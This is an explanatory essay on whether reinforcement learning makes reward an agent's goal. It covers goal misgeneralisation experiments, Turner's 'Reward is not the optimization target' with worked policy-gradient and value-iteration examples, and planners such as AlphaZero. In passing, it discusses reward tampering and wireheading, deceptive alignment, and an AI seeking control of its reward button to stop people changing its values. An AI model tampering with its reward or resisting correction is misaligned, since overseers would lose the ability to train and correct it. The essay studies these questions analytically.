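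Here the agent had learned to value keys for their own sake, although its designers had rewarded it only for opening chests with them. Koch and colleagues suggest that keys made a good proxy because the agent found them more often than it received rewards. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilt the environment to separate the two goals more clearly. An agent that values keys for their own sake behaves much like one that values only chests in levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, but in levels with 10 keys and 3 chests it makes long detours for keys and reaches the chests late.

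Some later uses of "goal misgeneralisation" are looser. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) applies the term to an agent trained on a single layout, with the goal always in the top right corner. When the goal or the lava moved, the agent got stuck. By Shah and colleagues' definition this would be a failure of capability, because the agent, like the trash robot that has memorised its turns, didn't competently pursue anything.

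### An agent that could see its reward

Unlike the agents above, one described by Shah and colleagues received its past reward as an input. It had to visit several coloured spheres in a simulated 3D world with obstacles, in an order that changed from episode to episode. It received a positive reward for visiting the correct next sphere and a negative one for visiting a wrong sphere. In training, a partner often visited the spheres in the correct order. The agent learned to follow this expert, and to remember the order if the expert disappeared partway through.

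Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it, received repeated negative rewards, and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. The reward function was correct throughout, and the agent had enough information to discover its mistake. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is an ordinary failure of capability.

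The anti-expert experiment is a better test than CoinRun of whether an agent pursues reward, because the agent could observe its reward and, if it cared about it, had good reason to stop following the anti-expert. But the partner in training had always been right, so the agent had never needed to check its reward while following and may not have learned what the number meant. The designers had also trained it to predict the partner's position, which may have made following easier to learn.

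Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralisation, although this one had appeared in other researchers' work. Such examples show that the effect is possible, but not how common it is.

### Inside the maze network

Until then, the evidence for these goals had come from behaviour. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for a goal inside one of the networks that Koch and colleagues had trained to find cheese. Alex Turner proposed and supervised the study. The network received an image of the maze and chose among five actions. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right, and reaching it earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode.

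Mini and colleagues first ran the agent in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the top right corner. It reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A statistical model predicted the outcome of a run with 82.4% accuracy from three distances, including the distance from the fork in the path to the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after allowing for the length of the path, so the agent seems to have responded to cheese that looked close. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network had at least two goals, and that the maze determined which one it pursued.

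They then examined a layer about halfway through the network. That layer represents the maze as 128 grids of 16 × 16 numbers, called channels. In 11 of these channels, the high numbers appeared at the cheese's position and moved when the cheese moved.

To check that the network used this information, Mini and colleagues replaced the numbers in the 11 channels with those from a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, compared with 40% when it was in a different place. The channels therefore influence the agent mainly by representing the cheese's position, though they carry some other information too.

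Finally, Mini and colleagues chose a location in the maze and changed the matching number in channel 55 to 5.5, leaving the layer's other 32,767 numbers alone. The agent often walked to the chosen location and ignored the real cheese. To measure this more exactly, they removed the cheese and calculated the average probability, per step, that the agent would take the direct path to a chosen square. In 13 × 13 mazes this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. An agent acting at random would score 0.2. The edit worked less well for squares far from the path to the top right corner. Putting real cheese on a square worked better than any edit, so the network must also track cheese in ways they didn't find.

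These results suggest that the network represents a target state separately from its skill at reaching it, since after the edit the agent navigated with the same ability but went somewhere else. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses "internally-represented goals" broadly enough to include implicit representations that function as a learned reward model, and the cheese channels seem to fit that description.

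Another interpretation is that Mini and colleagues changed where the agent "saw" cheese without changing its goal. Some of their results support this. When they subtracted the change that the cheese normally makes to the layer's numbers, the agent often behaved as if it couldn't see the cheese. The edit can't rule out that the agent wanted reward and expected to get it from cheese, since such an agent would also walk towards imaginary cheese. But assuming that it wanted reward doesn't improve the prediction here, because the cheese and the corner already account for where the agent goes.

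### Goals left over from earlier training

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when the rewarded object changes partway through training. Their agents searched small mazes for an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Reaching it gave a reward of 1, and each step that didn't reach it gave a reward of −0.1. They trained 12 agents on one object each and 96 on one object followed by another. They then tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, having it choose between the two objects in each pair 100 times.

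These agents chose between objects fairly consistently, although they had never been trained to make such choices. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of what Koch and colleagues saw with the yellow star. Agents also still valued features of their first object after training on the second.

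Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the value of the rewarded object to a fixed level and then stops. Suppose that level is 4, and all features start at 0 and are equally easy to learn.

| Training so far | Red | Black | Cross | Value of red cross | Value of black cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
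| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

In the second stage, the black cross already has a value of 2 because it is a cross. Training adds only the missing 2, divided between "black" and "cross", and nothing lowers the value of "red". In this simplified case, the agent still prefers the red cross, although its latest training rewarded only the black one. The full model also allows some features to be easier to learn than others. Brown and Young fitted this model only to agents with one stage of training, and it successfully predicted the preferences of agents with two stages.

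An agent's goals therefore can't always be inferred from the reward it was most recently trained on. The evidence comes from one kind of network, one learning algorithm and one training run for each sequence. The order of the stages mattered less overall than the table might suggest, since a version of the model that ignored order did almost as well.

### Whether reward was ever a candidate

The CoinRun agent received only an image of the game. Its world contained no button, training computer or other sign that a reward process existed. Even if it had formed the idea of reward, no action in the game could have changed how the program calculated it. The same was true of the agents that looked for cheese, gems and keys. All these agents resemble the trash robot while the door to the button is still locked. They show that reward-trained agents can be competent without making reward their goal,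 but not that an agent which understood its training would do the same. Shah and colleagues' agent is a partial exception, because it could see its reward but couldn't tamper with it.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that reward tampering can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralisation. The task and the reward signal go together in training, as the coin and the end of the level did, so an agent could pursue the signal unnoticed until it had another way to raise it. Koch and colleagues expected agents to learn proxies that are simple and easy to predict. Reward was neither simple nor easy to predict for an agent that saw only pixels, but it could be both for a language model that has read about how developers train such models. In 2026 researchers began to measure whether reward-seeking had become a proxy goal for language models.

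In CoinRun, moving the coin during training discourages an agent from running to the wall, because it will miss some coins and lose reward. This remedy may not work when the proxy is reward itself, because an agent that competently pursues reward never loses any by doing so, however much the training levels vary.

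## The 2022 argument that reward shapes an agent without becoming its goal

In 2022 Alex Turner, who later supervised the maze network study, argued that reinforcement learning generally won't produce agents whose main goal is reward. He argued that this holds even for agents that, unlike the CoinRun agent, know exactly where reward comes from. Turner still believed that trained agents try to maximise reward when he finished his PhD on the theory of reinforcement learning, and he wrote *Reward is not the optimization target* to explain why this was a mistake.

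Mikulik had already argued that a trained agent's objective can differ from its reward function. Turner goes further and doubts that a trained agent will strongly optimise any reward signal. On this view, a reward function is a schedule for strengthening some behaviours over others, and reading it as a description of a goal is a category error.

### What Turner claims

Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that gets a lot of reward and, when it can't have both, reliably chooses reward over completing the task. A person who optimised reward in this sense would choose the reward they get from eating pizza over the pizza itself. The definition is about choices, so an agent could meet it without representing reward internally or searching for ways to get it. A good training record isn't enough to show that an agent meets it. A trash robot that has binned every can for a year has collected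 all the available reward, but we can't tell from its record whether it would bin a can or press its reward button if it had to choose.

The essay makes two claims, and the evidence for them is very different. The strong claim is a prediction that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to value reward for its own sake and above other things. The weak claim is only that the training method does not guarantee a reward optimiser, so anyone who expects one needs to explain how it would arise.

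In September 2023 Turner added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE, the simplest, and the more elaborate PPO (proximal policy optimisation). The original text often referred to reinforcement learning agents in general. The restriction excludes the value-based robot and agents that plan. The essay still covers a lot, because developers use policy gradient methods to fine-tune large language models.

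### What the update does with reward

Turner's account of training starts with credit assignment, the process that identifies which decisions led to a reward and makes them more likely in similar situations. In Turner's phrase, "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". The essay originally said that reward strengthens whatever computations came before it. In November 2022 Turner added a correction saying that this is not true in general, and now says that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. Training can also create new behaviour, but Turner expects it to build on what the network already has. For example, an agent that already runs from wolves can easily learn to run from large furry animals after a bear frightens it.

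Turner suggests calling reward a "cognition-updater" to avoid the pleasant associations of the word "reward". The essay's main example is the trash robot and its button. Suppose the robot learns that the button updates its cognition. Turner asks why it would want to press the button, since past updates strengthened its dispositions about trash but did not strengthen any about updates.

The derivation of REINFORCE is a good check on this account, because it shows exactly where reward enters. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a later chapter of its tutorial, goes through it in a few steps. Let τ (tau) be an episode, θ (theta) the network's weights, P(τ | θ) the probability that a policy with those weights produces the episode, and R(τ) the total reward in it. The average total reward is

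J(θ) = Σ P(τ | θ) · R(τ)

where the sum runs over all possible episodes. The aim is to change θ in the direction that increases J fastest, which is the gradient ∇J(θ). The total reward of a given episode doesn't depend on the weights, so only P contributes to the gradient. Since the derivative of log x is 1/x, ∇P equals P · ∇log P, and therefore

∇J(θ) = Σ P(τ | θ) · ∇log P(τ | θ) · R(τ)

This is an average over the episodes that the policy produces, so the training program can estimate it by letting the robot act.

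The probability of an episode is a product. It multiplies the probability of the starting state, the probability of each action, and the probability of each change in the environment. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the weights affect only the actions, so the other terms have a gradient of zero. The update after one episode is

θ ← θ + η · R(τ) · Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took at step t, and η (eta) is the learning rate, which sets the size of the change. Practical versions credit each action only with the rewards that came after it, and subtract a baseline such as a critic's value estimate. Both refinements make the updates less noisy, and OpenAI shows that neither changes the average update.

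Reward appears in the update only as a number that multiplies the change to the weights, and the update has the same form whether the robot earned the reward by binning a can or by pressing a button. Turner is right that nothing in the equation makes the policy represent reward or aim at it, but the equation doesn't prevent this either. If the robot chose an action because it predicted a reward, the update will tend to strengthen that way of choosing. Turner accepts this, and says that someone who eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be is on a path to becoming a reward optimiser.

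The derivation also starts from the aim of maximising J, so reward is the target of the training algorithm. The dispute is about the target of the policy, and people easily misunderstand which of the two someone means. In a later retrospective on *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner describes challenging Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio after a talk about reinforcement learning and reward maximisation. A reader suggested that Bengio had meant the algorithm while Turner meant the policy. Turner was fairly sure that Bengio had meant trained policies, partly because the next slide cited Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, but he found Bengio's later clarifications hard to reconcile with the slides.

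### A button worth ten cans

Suppose the trash robot makes one choice per episode. It can bin a can for a reward of 1, idle for 0, or press the button for 10. Its policy is a softmax, which gives each action a score called a logit and converts the logits into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(θ(a)) / Σ exp(θ(b))

The sum covers all three actions. If the robot takes action a and gets reward R, REINFORCE raises the logit of a by η(1 − π(a))R and lowers the logit of each other action b by ηπ(b)R. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the average change in each logit as

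η · π(a) · (r(a) − r̄)

where r(a) is the reward for the action and r̄ is the average reward under the current policy. The probability of the action multiplies everything else, so even a very large reward has little effect on average if the robot almost never collects it.

The table compares two starting policies that differ only in the logit for the button. Both have logits of 2 for binning and 1 for idling. The updates are averages for a learning rate of 1.

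| Action | Probability, button at −8 | Average update | Probability, button at −2 | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin a can | 73% | +0.196 | 72% | +0.106 |
| Idle | 27% | −0.197 | 27% | −0.227 |
| Press the button | 0.003% | +0.0003 | 1.3% | +0.121 |

In the first case, a robot with a fixed policy would have about a 3% chance of pressing the button at least once in 1,000 episodes. Otherwise, its training would contain no information about the reward of 10. Learning makes a press even less likely, because each binned can raises the logit for binning. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no baseline, the chance of a press in the first 1,000 episodes falls to about 1%, and the button's probability after those episodes is about 1 in 190,000. With continued training, the robot would need roughly four million episodes to have an even chance of pressing it once.

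With the button at −2, the robot will almost certainly press it within 1,000 episodes, and probably within the first hundred or so. The average update for the button (0.12) is already slightly larger than for binning (0.11). Once a press is more than a ninth as likely as idling, the average reward exceeds 1, so binning a can becomes worse than average and its logit starts to fall too.

The equation and the rewards are the same in both cases, but the starting policy differs, and this affects what the robot happens to try. The learning rate also matters. If the first robot does press the button once at the outset, the probability of another press is still only about 1 in 6,200 with a learning rate of 0.1, but rises to 97% with a learning rate of 1.

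This sensitivity exists even without sampling noise. Mei and colleagues ran the exact average update on three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%, the policy was close to optimal after 100 updates. When they swapped the first two probabilities, the policy drifted towards the second-best action and took more than 7,000 updates to move away from it. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proves that in some problems the time a policy spends stuck like this is inversely proportional to the best action's starting probability.

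If training never stopped, though, the robot would eventually settle on pressing the button. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that in one-step problems like this one, the policy converges to the best action with probability 1 for any constant learning rate. As one action approaches certainty, its factor of 1 − π(a) approaches zero, so the policy commits to it more and more slowly and keeps trying alternatives. In the robot's case, until the reward of 10 first has any effect, the expected number of presses grows with the square root of the number of episodes, slowly but without limit.

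In practice the wait can be very long. The same study ran a four-action problem for a million steps, ten times at each of several learning rates. At the two lower rates every run quickly approached the best action, but one run at a learning rate of 100 and three at 1,000 were still stuck at the end. Turner himself objects to such guarantees because a real agent won't try every action, since some would destroy it.

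Better algorithms could shorten the wait. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, trace the slow escape partly to worse-than-average actions. When the robot idles and does badly, ordinary training shifts probability to its other actions, mostly to the one that already dominates. Their method gives more weight to surprising outcomes that are better than average. They prove that the time needed to leave a poor action then grows only with the logarithm of how unlikely the better action was at the start. A method like this would help the robot learn more from a rare press, but only if a press occurs.

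One objection is that a robot might hit the button by accident early in training. Turner replies that its makers should keep the button out of reach until the robot can foresee the effect of pressing it, as parents keep cocaine out of a crib. This is sensible advice, but in giving it Turner concedes that the outcome depends on how engineers arrange the training. So the example supports the weak claim that training doesn't guarantee a button-presser, but gives much less support to a general prediction that training won't produce one.

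### Pressing the button often is not the same as wanting reward

Even the robot that presses the button 97% of the time need not have reward as its goal. Its policy consists of three logits, which cannot represent why pressing the button produces reward. If someone cuts the wire, each press brings a reward of 0, so plain REINFORCE leaves the logits unchanged. The robot will keep pressing until the rewards from the few cans it still bins gradually shift its policy back towards binning. If someone moves the reward to the light switch, the robot will not go to the switch instead.

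This robot is not a reward optimiser under Turner's definition, even though it presses the button and leaves the can on the floor. The definition requires an agent to choose reward reliably, and this robot will choose a button that no longer gives reward over a light switch that now does. A reward optimiser would choose the switch. The first press and the habit that follows it are therefore weak evidence about an agent's goal, and tests that move the reward are much better.

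### Selecting for reward selects for what comes with it

Turner thinks that training doesn't have to produce agents that want reward, even though it keeps whatever earns reward. One could object that it should, but the same reasoning would wrongly predict that people want inclusive genetic fitness, because evolution selected animals for it. This fitness is roughly how well animals pass on their genes, directly and through relatives. People want food, friends and children, and mostly don't care how many copies of their genes exist.

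One counterexample refutes the rule that selecting for something always produces agents that pursue it, but it doesn't show how often the rule fails. The comparison between evolution and AI training also has a serious weakness. Until very recently no animal had the concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't strengthen a desire for it, whereas an AI system that knows how its developers train it could have the concept of reward from the start. In addition, people do want things closely tied to fitness, such as healthy grandchildren.

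Turner's second answer is similar to the example of the maze with red doors. Selecting for reward selects equally strongly for whatever always accompanies it, so selection doesn't favour reward over those other things, just as it didn't favour the coin over the end of the level in CoinRun.

But "equally" holds only if button presses perfectly match cans in the bin. Suppose the person with the button misses one can in twenty because the robot has its back turned. A robot that only wants cans in the bin earns an average of 0.95 per can, while one that wants the button pressed learns to hold each can up first and earns 1, so training will favour the second robot. A small mismatch can matter a lot, as it did when Koch and colleagues occasionally moved the coin during training.

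Turner could answer that training might equally produce a robot that likes binning cans in plain view. This is true, but each further flaw in the reward needs another adjustment to what the robot likes, whereas the goal "do what gets the button pressed" covers all of them. That goal helps only a robot that can work out what gets the button pressed, so the objection to Turner gets stronger as agents become more capable.

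Turner also uses humans as an example, since they learn partly from reward in the brain but don't usually devote their lives to stimulating it. Some people do care strongly about reward. Turner accepts that many care about it a little, and expects trained agents to have similar secondary values. In a footnote, Turner guesses that most people who weren't very hungry would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than eat the pizza without the pleasure. If pleasure is the brain's reward, those people are choosing as a reward optimiser would. Turner doubts that pleasure and reward are the same, and the work of Berridge and others on "liking", "wanting" and learning supports that doubt. But if nobody knows what corresponds to reward in the brain, human behaviour is poor evidence for either side. Human motivation may also have sources besides reinforcement learning.

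### Why an agent might leave the button alone

The essay also gives a reason for a capable agent to avoid the button deliberately. A robot that wants trash in the bin and understands training can foresee that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and bins less trash, so it has good reason not to press. In the worked example with a learning rate of 1, a single press cuts the robot's chance of binning a can from about three in four to about 1 in 1,500. The same reasoning applies to nearly any goal other than reward, and Turner thinks it is why people who have never tried an addictive drug may decide not to start.

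If such a robot controls its own exploration, it can keep the probability of pressing the button at zero, which a plain softmax policy can't do. The average update for the button is then also zero, whatever the reward for pressing it.

This argument needs the robot to have acquired a goal other than reward before it understands the button. It must also care about the future, predict how training would change it, and have enough control over its behaviour to act on the prediction. A robot that meets these conditions only late in training may have pressed the button many times by then. If its makers have switched learning off, a press can't change it, and this reason for avoiding the button disappears. (It would still have no reason to press, apart from curiosity.)

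Foresight can also make an agent seek reward. If the robot expects low reward to lead to updates it doesn't want, it has a reason to earn high reward during training to keep its current goal. Hubinger and colleagues described this possibility in 2019 and called it deceptive alignment. In training, such a robot could behave just like one that wants reward. But it pursues reward as a means of keeping its goal, so it isn't a counterexample to Turner's claim about what agents value for its own sake. The essay also quotes Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, as saying that an AI might want control of the button simply to stop people from changing its values.

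### Reward, utility and AIXI

The claim that reward isn't a utility function is partly about how designers should think. Turner recommends that they ask which behaviours a reward function will strengthen, instead of reading it as a statement of how good each outcome is, as many practitioners do. Turner considers reward shaping the clearest counterexample to that reading, because designers who use it reward steps towards a goal without thinking that the steps are good in themselves.

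The worm-hunting bird, which did best when rewarded mostly for doing something new, supports this. So do Brown and Young's agents, which still valued features of objects that no longer earned any reward. But Turner's original wording, that reward "does not express relative goodness", is too strong as a general claim. Bowling and colleagues proved that a reward function can express a designer's preferences exactly if those preferences satisfy the five axioms. The same numbers can both record what a designer wants and serve as multipliers in an update. Turner later made the weaker claim that reward doesn't automatically describe the trained AI's values, which is much easier to defend.

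Turner agrees with the pessimists about AIXI, writing that it "will always kill you and then wirehead forever" (stimulate its own reward signal directly) unless its reward never changes. Turner denies that this matters in practice, because as far as Turner knows, no real training method approaches AIXI in the limit. That is a fair objection to treating AIXI as a forecast, but it isn't evidence about what real training methods do approach. An agent that learned to predict reward and plan for it would resemble AIXI in the respect that matters.

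Turner concluded that researchers should stop looking for a reward function that would be safe to maximise, and study how training produces good or bad motives inside a network. They should also treat wireheading as unlikely unless someone can explain how thoughts about getting reward would come to drive an agent's decisions, and in 2022 Turner knew of no good explanation.

### The premise Turner withdrew

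An agent might come to value reward because it thinks about reward from the beginning. If a robot's early decisions include the thought "putting trash away will lead to reward", each reward will strengthen that thought. Turner replied in a 2022 essay that a robot working in a blue room could equally well think "putting trash away will lead to the wall being blue", yet nobody worries about robots becoming obsessed with blue walls. Turner's weakly held model was that an agent forms dispositions about things like trash first and about reward only later, when it already has other goals to protect.

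This is plausible for a network that starts from random weights and sees only images of an office, but much less so for a language model, which has been trained on text about reinforcement learning, graders and reward before it receives any reward. In 2025 Turner added a note to the essay saying that the 2022 reply didn't account for this. Turner wrote that pretraining could allow a model to have such thoughts early in reinforcement learning, and that training with human feedback "may well reinforce" them. Turner had mentioned in the original essay that pretraining would change the starting point, but hadn't yet tried to analyse how.

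The worked example shows how much this concession matters if we replace the button press with a third way of deciding, in which the robot bins the can because it expects a reward. This earns 1, the same as binning the can for its own sake. Suppose the robot initially acts on the reward motive with probability 1.3% and on the trash motive with probability 72%, and idles the rest of the time. The average updates are then 0.0035 for the reward motive and 0.19 for the trash motive. Both grow, but the trash motive grows about 55 times as fast because it started out about 55 times as likely. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes such dynamics as "rich-get-richer".

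The example treats each motive as a separate option, which is a big simplification because a real network could combine several in one decision. Still, it suggests that thoughts about reward don't become dominant just by occurring early. They also have to be common at the start or earn more reward than the alternatives. *Physics of RL* (2026) points out that a model could in principle earn full reward from a memorised table of good actions without representing reward at all, although models that reason about reward have emerged in practice.

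Losing this premise damages the strong claim more than the weak one. The argument about protecting goals assumed that the other goals came first, and the comparison with evolution works best when the agent can't conceive of what training selects for. The weak claim needs neither assumption. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed *Reward is not the optimization target* on the forum where Turner posted it, reached a similar view. Järviniemi still agrees that training an agent on reward doesn't by definition make it pursue reward, but considers some forms of reward-seeking very likely and regrets that readers could take the review to mean the opposite. Turner's 2025 note leaves the question to experiment.

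## Whether value estimates or planning make reward the goal, debated since 2022

Turner limits the argument to policy gradient methods, which leaves out agents that compare value estimates and agents that plan. The strongest theoretical case for reward as a goal concerns those agents. An agent that keeps improving its estimates of future reward and takes the action with the highest estimate should eventually collect as much reward as its environment allows, whatever it did at first.

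### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Value iteration is the simplest method with such a guarantee. The program has a complete model of the environment and a table with one value estimate per state. In each sweep, it replaces every estimate with the best figure it can find by looking one step ahead:

Vₖ₊₁(s) = maxₐ [r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₖ(s′)]

Here k counts the sweeps, r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. Van Roy (2025) proves in *Value Iteration* that the estimates converge to the values of the best policy from any starting point if there are finitely many states and actions and γ is below 1. They converge because each sweep multiplies the largest error in the table by at most γ. With γ at 0.9, an error of 10 shrinks to at most 3.5 after ten sweeps and 0.0003 after a hundred. The estimates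 still converge if the program updates some states more often than others, as long as it never stops updating any of them.

Q-learning, the method from Watkins's thesis, needs no model because it learns from the steps the agent actually takes. When action a in state s brings a reward r and leads to state s′, the update is

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)]

In 1992, Watkins and Peter Dayan published a detailed proof that Q-learning's estimates converge to the true values with probability 1 under certain conditions. These conditions, as set out in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (Regehr and Ayoub, 2021), again include finitely many states and actions and a γ below 1. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often. The learning rates α for each state and action must add up to infinity, while their squares must have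 a finite sum. A rate of 1/n on the nth try meets both requirements, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit but 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65.

This theorem is about the estimates, not the agent's behaviour. An agent that acted at random forever would learn the same values, but would maximise reward only once it started using them to choose actions. The proof also assumes that the estimates are stored in a table. If a neural network produces them, as in most modern systems, an update for one state changes the estimates for others, and learning can become unstable.

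### A reward on the tenth step

Suppose an agent starts at one end of a corridor with ten positions. At each position it can leave through a side door, which ends the episode with a reward of 1, or walk on. Walking on earns nothing until the tenth step, which brings a reward of 10 and ends the episode. With γ at 0.9, that reward is worth 10 × 0.9⁹, or about 3.9, at the start, so the best policy is to keep walking. If all the estimates start at 0, value iteration takes ten sweeps to find this policy.

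| Sweep | How far back the large reward has spread | Estimate there | Estimate at the start | Best first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tenth position | 10 | 1 | Side door |
| 2 | Ninth position | 9 | 1 | Side door |
| 5 | Sixth position | 6.6 | 1 | Side door |
| 9 | Second position | 4.3 | 1 | Side door |
| 10 | First position | 3.9 | 3.9 | Walk on |

The number of sweeps needed depends heavily on the order of the updates. In the corridor, one sweep is enough if the program starts at the far end and works backwards. Van Roy gives a similar example, in which updating all the states at once takes as many sweeps as there are states, while updating them one at a time takes only one.

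The best policy also depends on the discount factor, γ. If γ is below about 0.77, the far reward is worth less than 1 at the start, and the agent should take the first door. The theorems guarantee maximum discounted reward for a discount factor that the engineer chose.

A Q-learning agent has to walk the corridor to find out what is at the end. Suppose it has tried all the side doors but has never reached the large reward, so its estimates favour the door at every position. If it chooses between the two actions at random one time in ten, it walks on with probability 5% at each position and reaches the end in about one episode in 10 trillion. This agent meets the theorem's condition on exploration, because it would visit every position infinitely often if it ran forever, but in practice it would never learn about the large reward.

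If the engineer starts every estimate at 10 instead of 0, each use of a door lowers that door's estimate, and the agent reaches the far end within a few dozen episodes.

### Rewards the agent has never experienced

Turner objects that the theorems don't apply to real agents, because no real agent explores every state and action. If they did apply to people, Turner argues, the high reward from cocaine on the other side of the world would spread back through everyone's value estimates until they all set off to find it. In the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes similarly argues that complete exploration would include dropping an anvil on one's own head, so designers will presumably build agents that choose when to explore.

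In the comments, Turner repeats the argument for leaving the button alone, using the example of an agent that has always earned a reward of 1 for raspberries. The agent stays out of a maze containing a blueberry with a reward of 100 to avoid becoming a blueberry-seeker. Another commenter, jacob_cannell, calls this a "bizarre combination" of abilities, arguing that an agent that can predict how rewards will change it can also predict the reward of 100, and that any sensible planner would go and get it.

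This reply assumes that an agent that predicts a reward will base its choices on that prediction. A planner that scores imagined futures by their predicted reward does this. But a planner could instead score them by something it has learned to value, such as raspberries. It could then accurately predict the reward of 100 and still not pursue it.

Planning also weakens Turner's objection because a planner can find a reward it has never experienced. With a map of the corridor that marks the reward of 10, it can compare the eleven possible plans (the ten doors and the far end) and walk straight to the reward on its first visit. But this works only if the planner's model predicts reward correctly in a new situation, which the theorems don't guarantee.

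Most planners also can look only a limited number of steps ahead. Suppose the planner in the corridor imagines five steps and relies on a value estimate for the sixth position. If that estimate is the correct 6.6, walking on scores 0.9⁵ × 6.6, or 3.9, and the planner walks on. If the estimate is 1, because the agent has only ever used the doors, walking on scores 0.59 and the planner takes the first door. So even an agent that searches for reward may never pursue a large one if its search ends before reaching it and its value estimates are wrong.

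### What AlphaZero, MuZero and Dreamer search for

AlphaZero, whose play at Go was the main evidence in "Reward is enough", also plays chess and shogi (Japanese chess). It searches possible moves using the rules of the game and a neural network that takes a position and outputs a value estimate and a probability for each move. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained the network on games the program played against itself. Training brings the value estimate closer to the result of the game (−1, 0 or +1) and the move probabilities closer to the search's move choices.

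To choose a move, AlphaZero simulates many continuations, favouring moves that have a high probability, a high value and few previous visits. Nearly all of them stop well before the end of the game, and the network estimates the value of the position reached. The search therefore looks mainly for positions that the network rates as likely wins. It uses actual results only when the end of the game is close enough for a continuation to reach it.

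*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which learns a model that predicts the next reward, the value and the best move. MuZero doesn't need the rules of the game, and the model's internal states don't have to resemble the board or screen. Its search adds up the predicted rewards along an imagined sequence of moves, then adds an estimate of the final state's value. This makes MuZero quite close to an agent that plans for reward.

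Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested how much MuZero relies on search once trained. Longer searches helped a great deal in Go but only slightly in Atari games, where the gains stopped at about 100 simulations per move. MuZero still played Atari well when its policy network chose every move without search. The researchers suggest that the policy had absorbed the benefits of searching. An agent that learned by planning for reward can apparently play well afterwards without predicting reward.

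Dreamer is a family of methods that do all their planning during training. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that the third version handled more than 150 tasks with the same settings and was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human examples. Dreamer learns a model of its world and uses it to imagine episodes. *MuDreamer* (2024) describes how a value network learns to predict the future reward in these episodes, while a policy network learns to maximise it. The policy's update, as given in *Reinforcement Learning*, has the same form as REINFORCE with a critic as baseline, except that the episodes are imaginary.

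Dreamer acts by running its policy network without searching, which *Edge General Intelligence Through World Models and Agentic AI* (2025) contrasts with "planning at each step". One of Turner's critics cited Dreamer as a step towards agents that maximise reward. That description fits its results, since it earns a lot of reward. But its trained policy chooses actions in the same way as the policies in Turner's essay, so it is weak evidence against Turner.

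### Whether AlphaZero optimises reward

Turner denies that reward is the optimisation target even in AlphaZero. Turner argues that most of AlphaZero's strength comes from a learned evaluator, so the trained system might be pursuing something that was correlated with reward during training, such as winning, capturing pieces or "something stranger". The pseudonymous writer gwern replied that the network is only a cache for the search. With enough time, the search would follow every line of play to the end of the game and replace every estimate with a real result. Go programs of this kind also give up territory when they're ahead to make the win safer, and take big risks when they're behind, which is consistent with a reward that depended on winning and not on the margin.

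The point about unlimited time is correct, but AlphaZero never has anything close to unlimited time. A chess position has roughly 35 legal moves on average, so there are about 1.5 million ways to play the next four moves, two for each side. AlphaZero examines about 80,000 positions per second, so it would need 19 seconds to examine them all. In the middle of a game, its choice of move depends heavily on its value estimates.

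The behaviour of the Go programs is better evidence for gwern's position, because it suggests that their value estimates follow winning more closely than a proxy such as territory. It can't show that a program prefers reward to winning, because no legal move in Go makes the computer record a win that hasn't happened. AlphaZero has therefore never faced a choice between the two like the trash robot's choice between the button and the can.

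Turner has since proposed calling a planning agent "reward-driven" if most of its optimisation comes from searching directly on reward rather than from the learned evaluator. By that test, AlphaZero is reward-driven a few moves from checkmate but hardly at all in the opening.

### A critic that stays in use

Byrnes expects advanced planning agents to score their plans with learned value estimates too. For example, an AI might have a vague idea for a new kind of microscope. Its designers could hardly write a reward function that scores an idea this abstract, but a learned value function could score it by generalising from earlier ideas.

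Byrnes thinks the human brain is roughly an actor-critic system with a model of the world. The model learns by predicting what will happen next. The critic learns from reward to judge thoughts and plans. The reward function is innate and responds to things like hunger, sex and friendship. On this account, people want whatever their critic rates highly. Reward trained the critic, but a plan to visit a friend may appeal to someone because of the friend, without any thought of reward.

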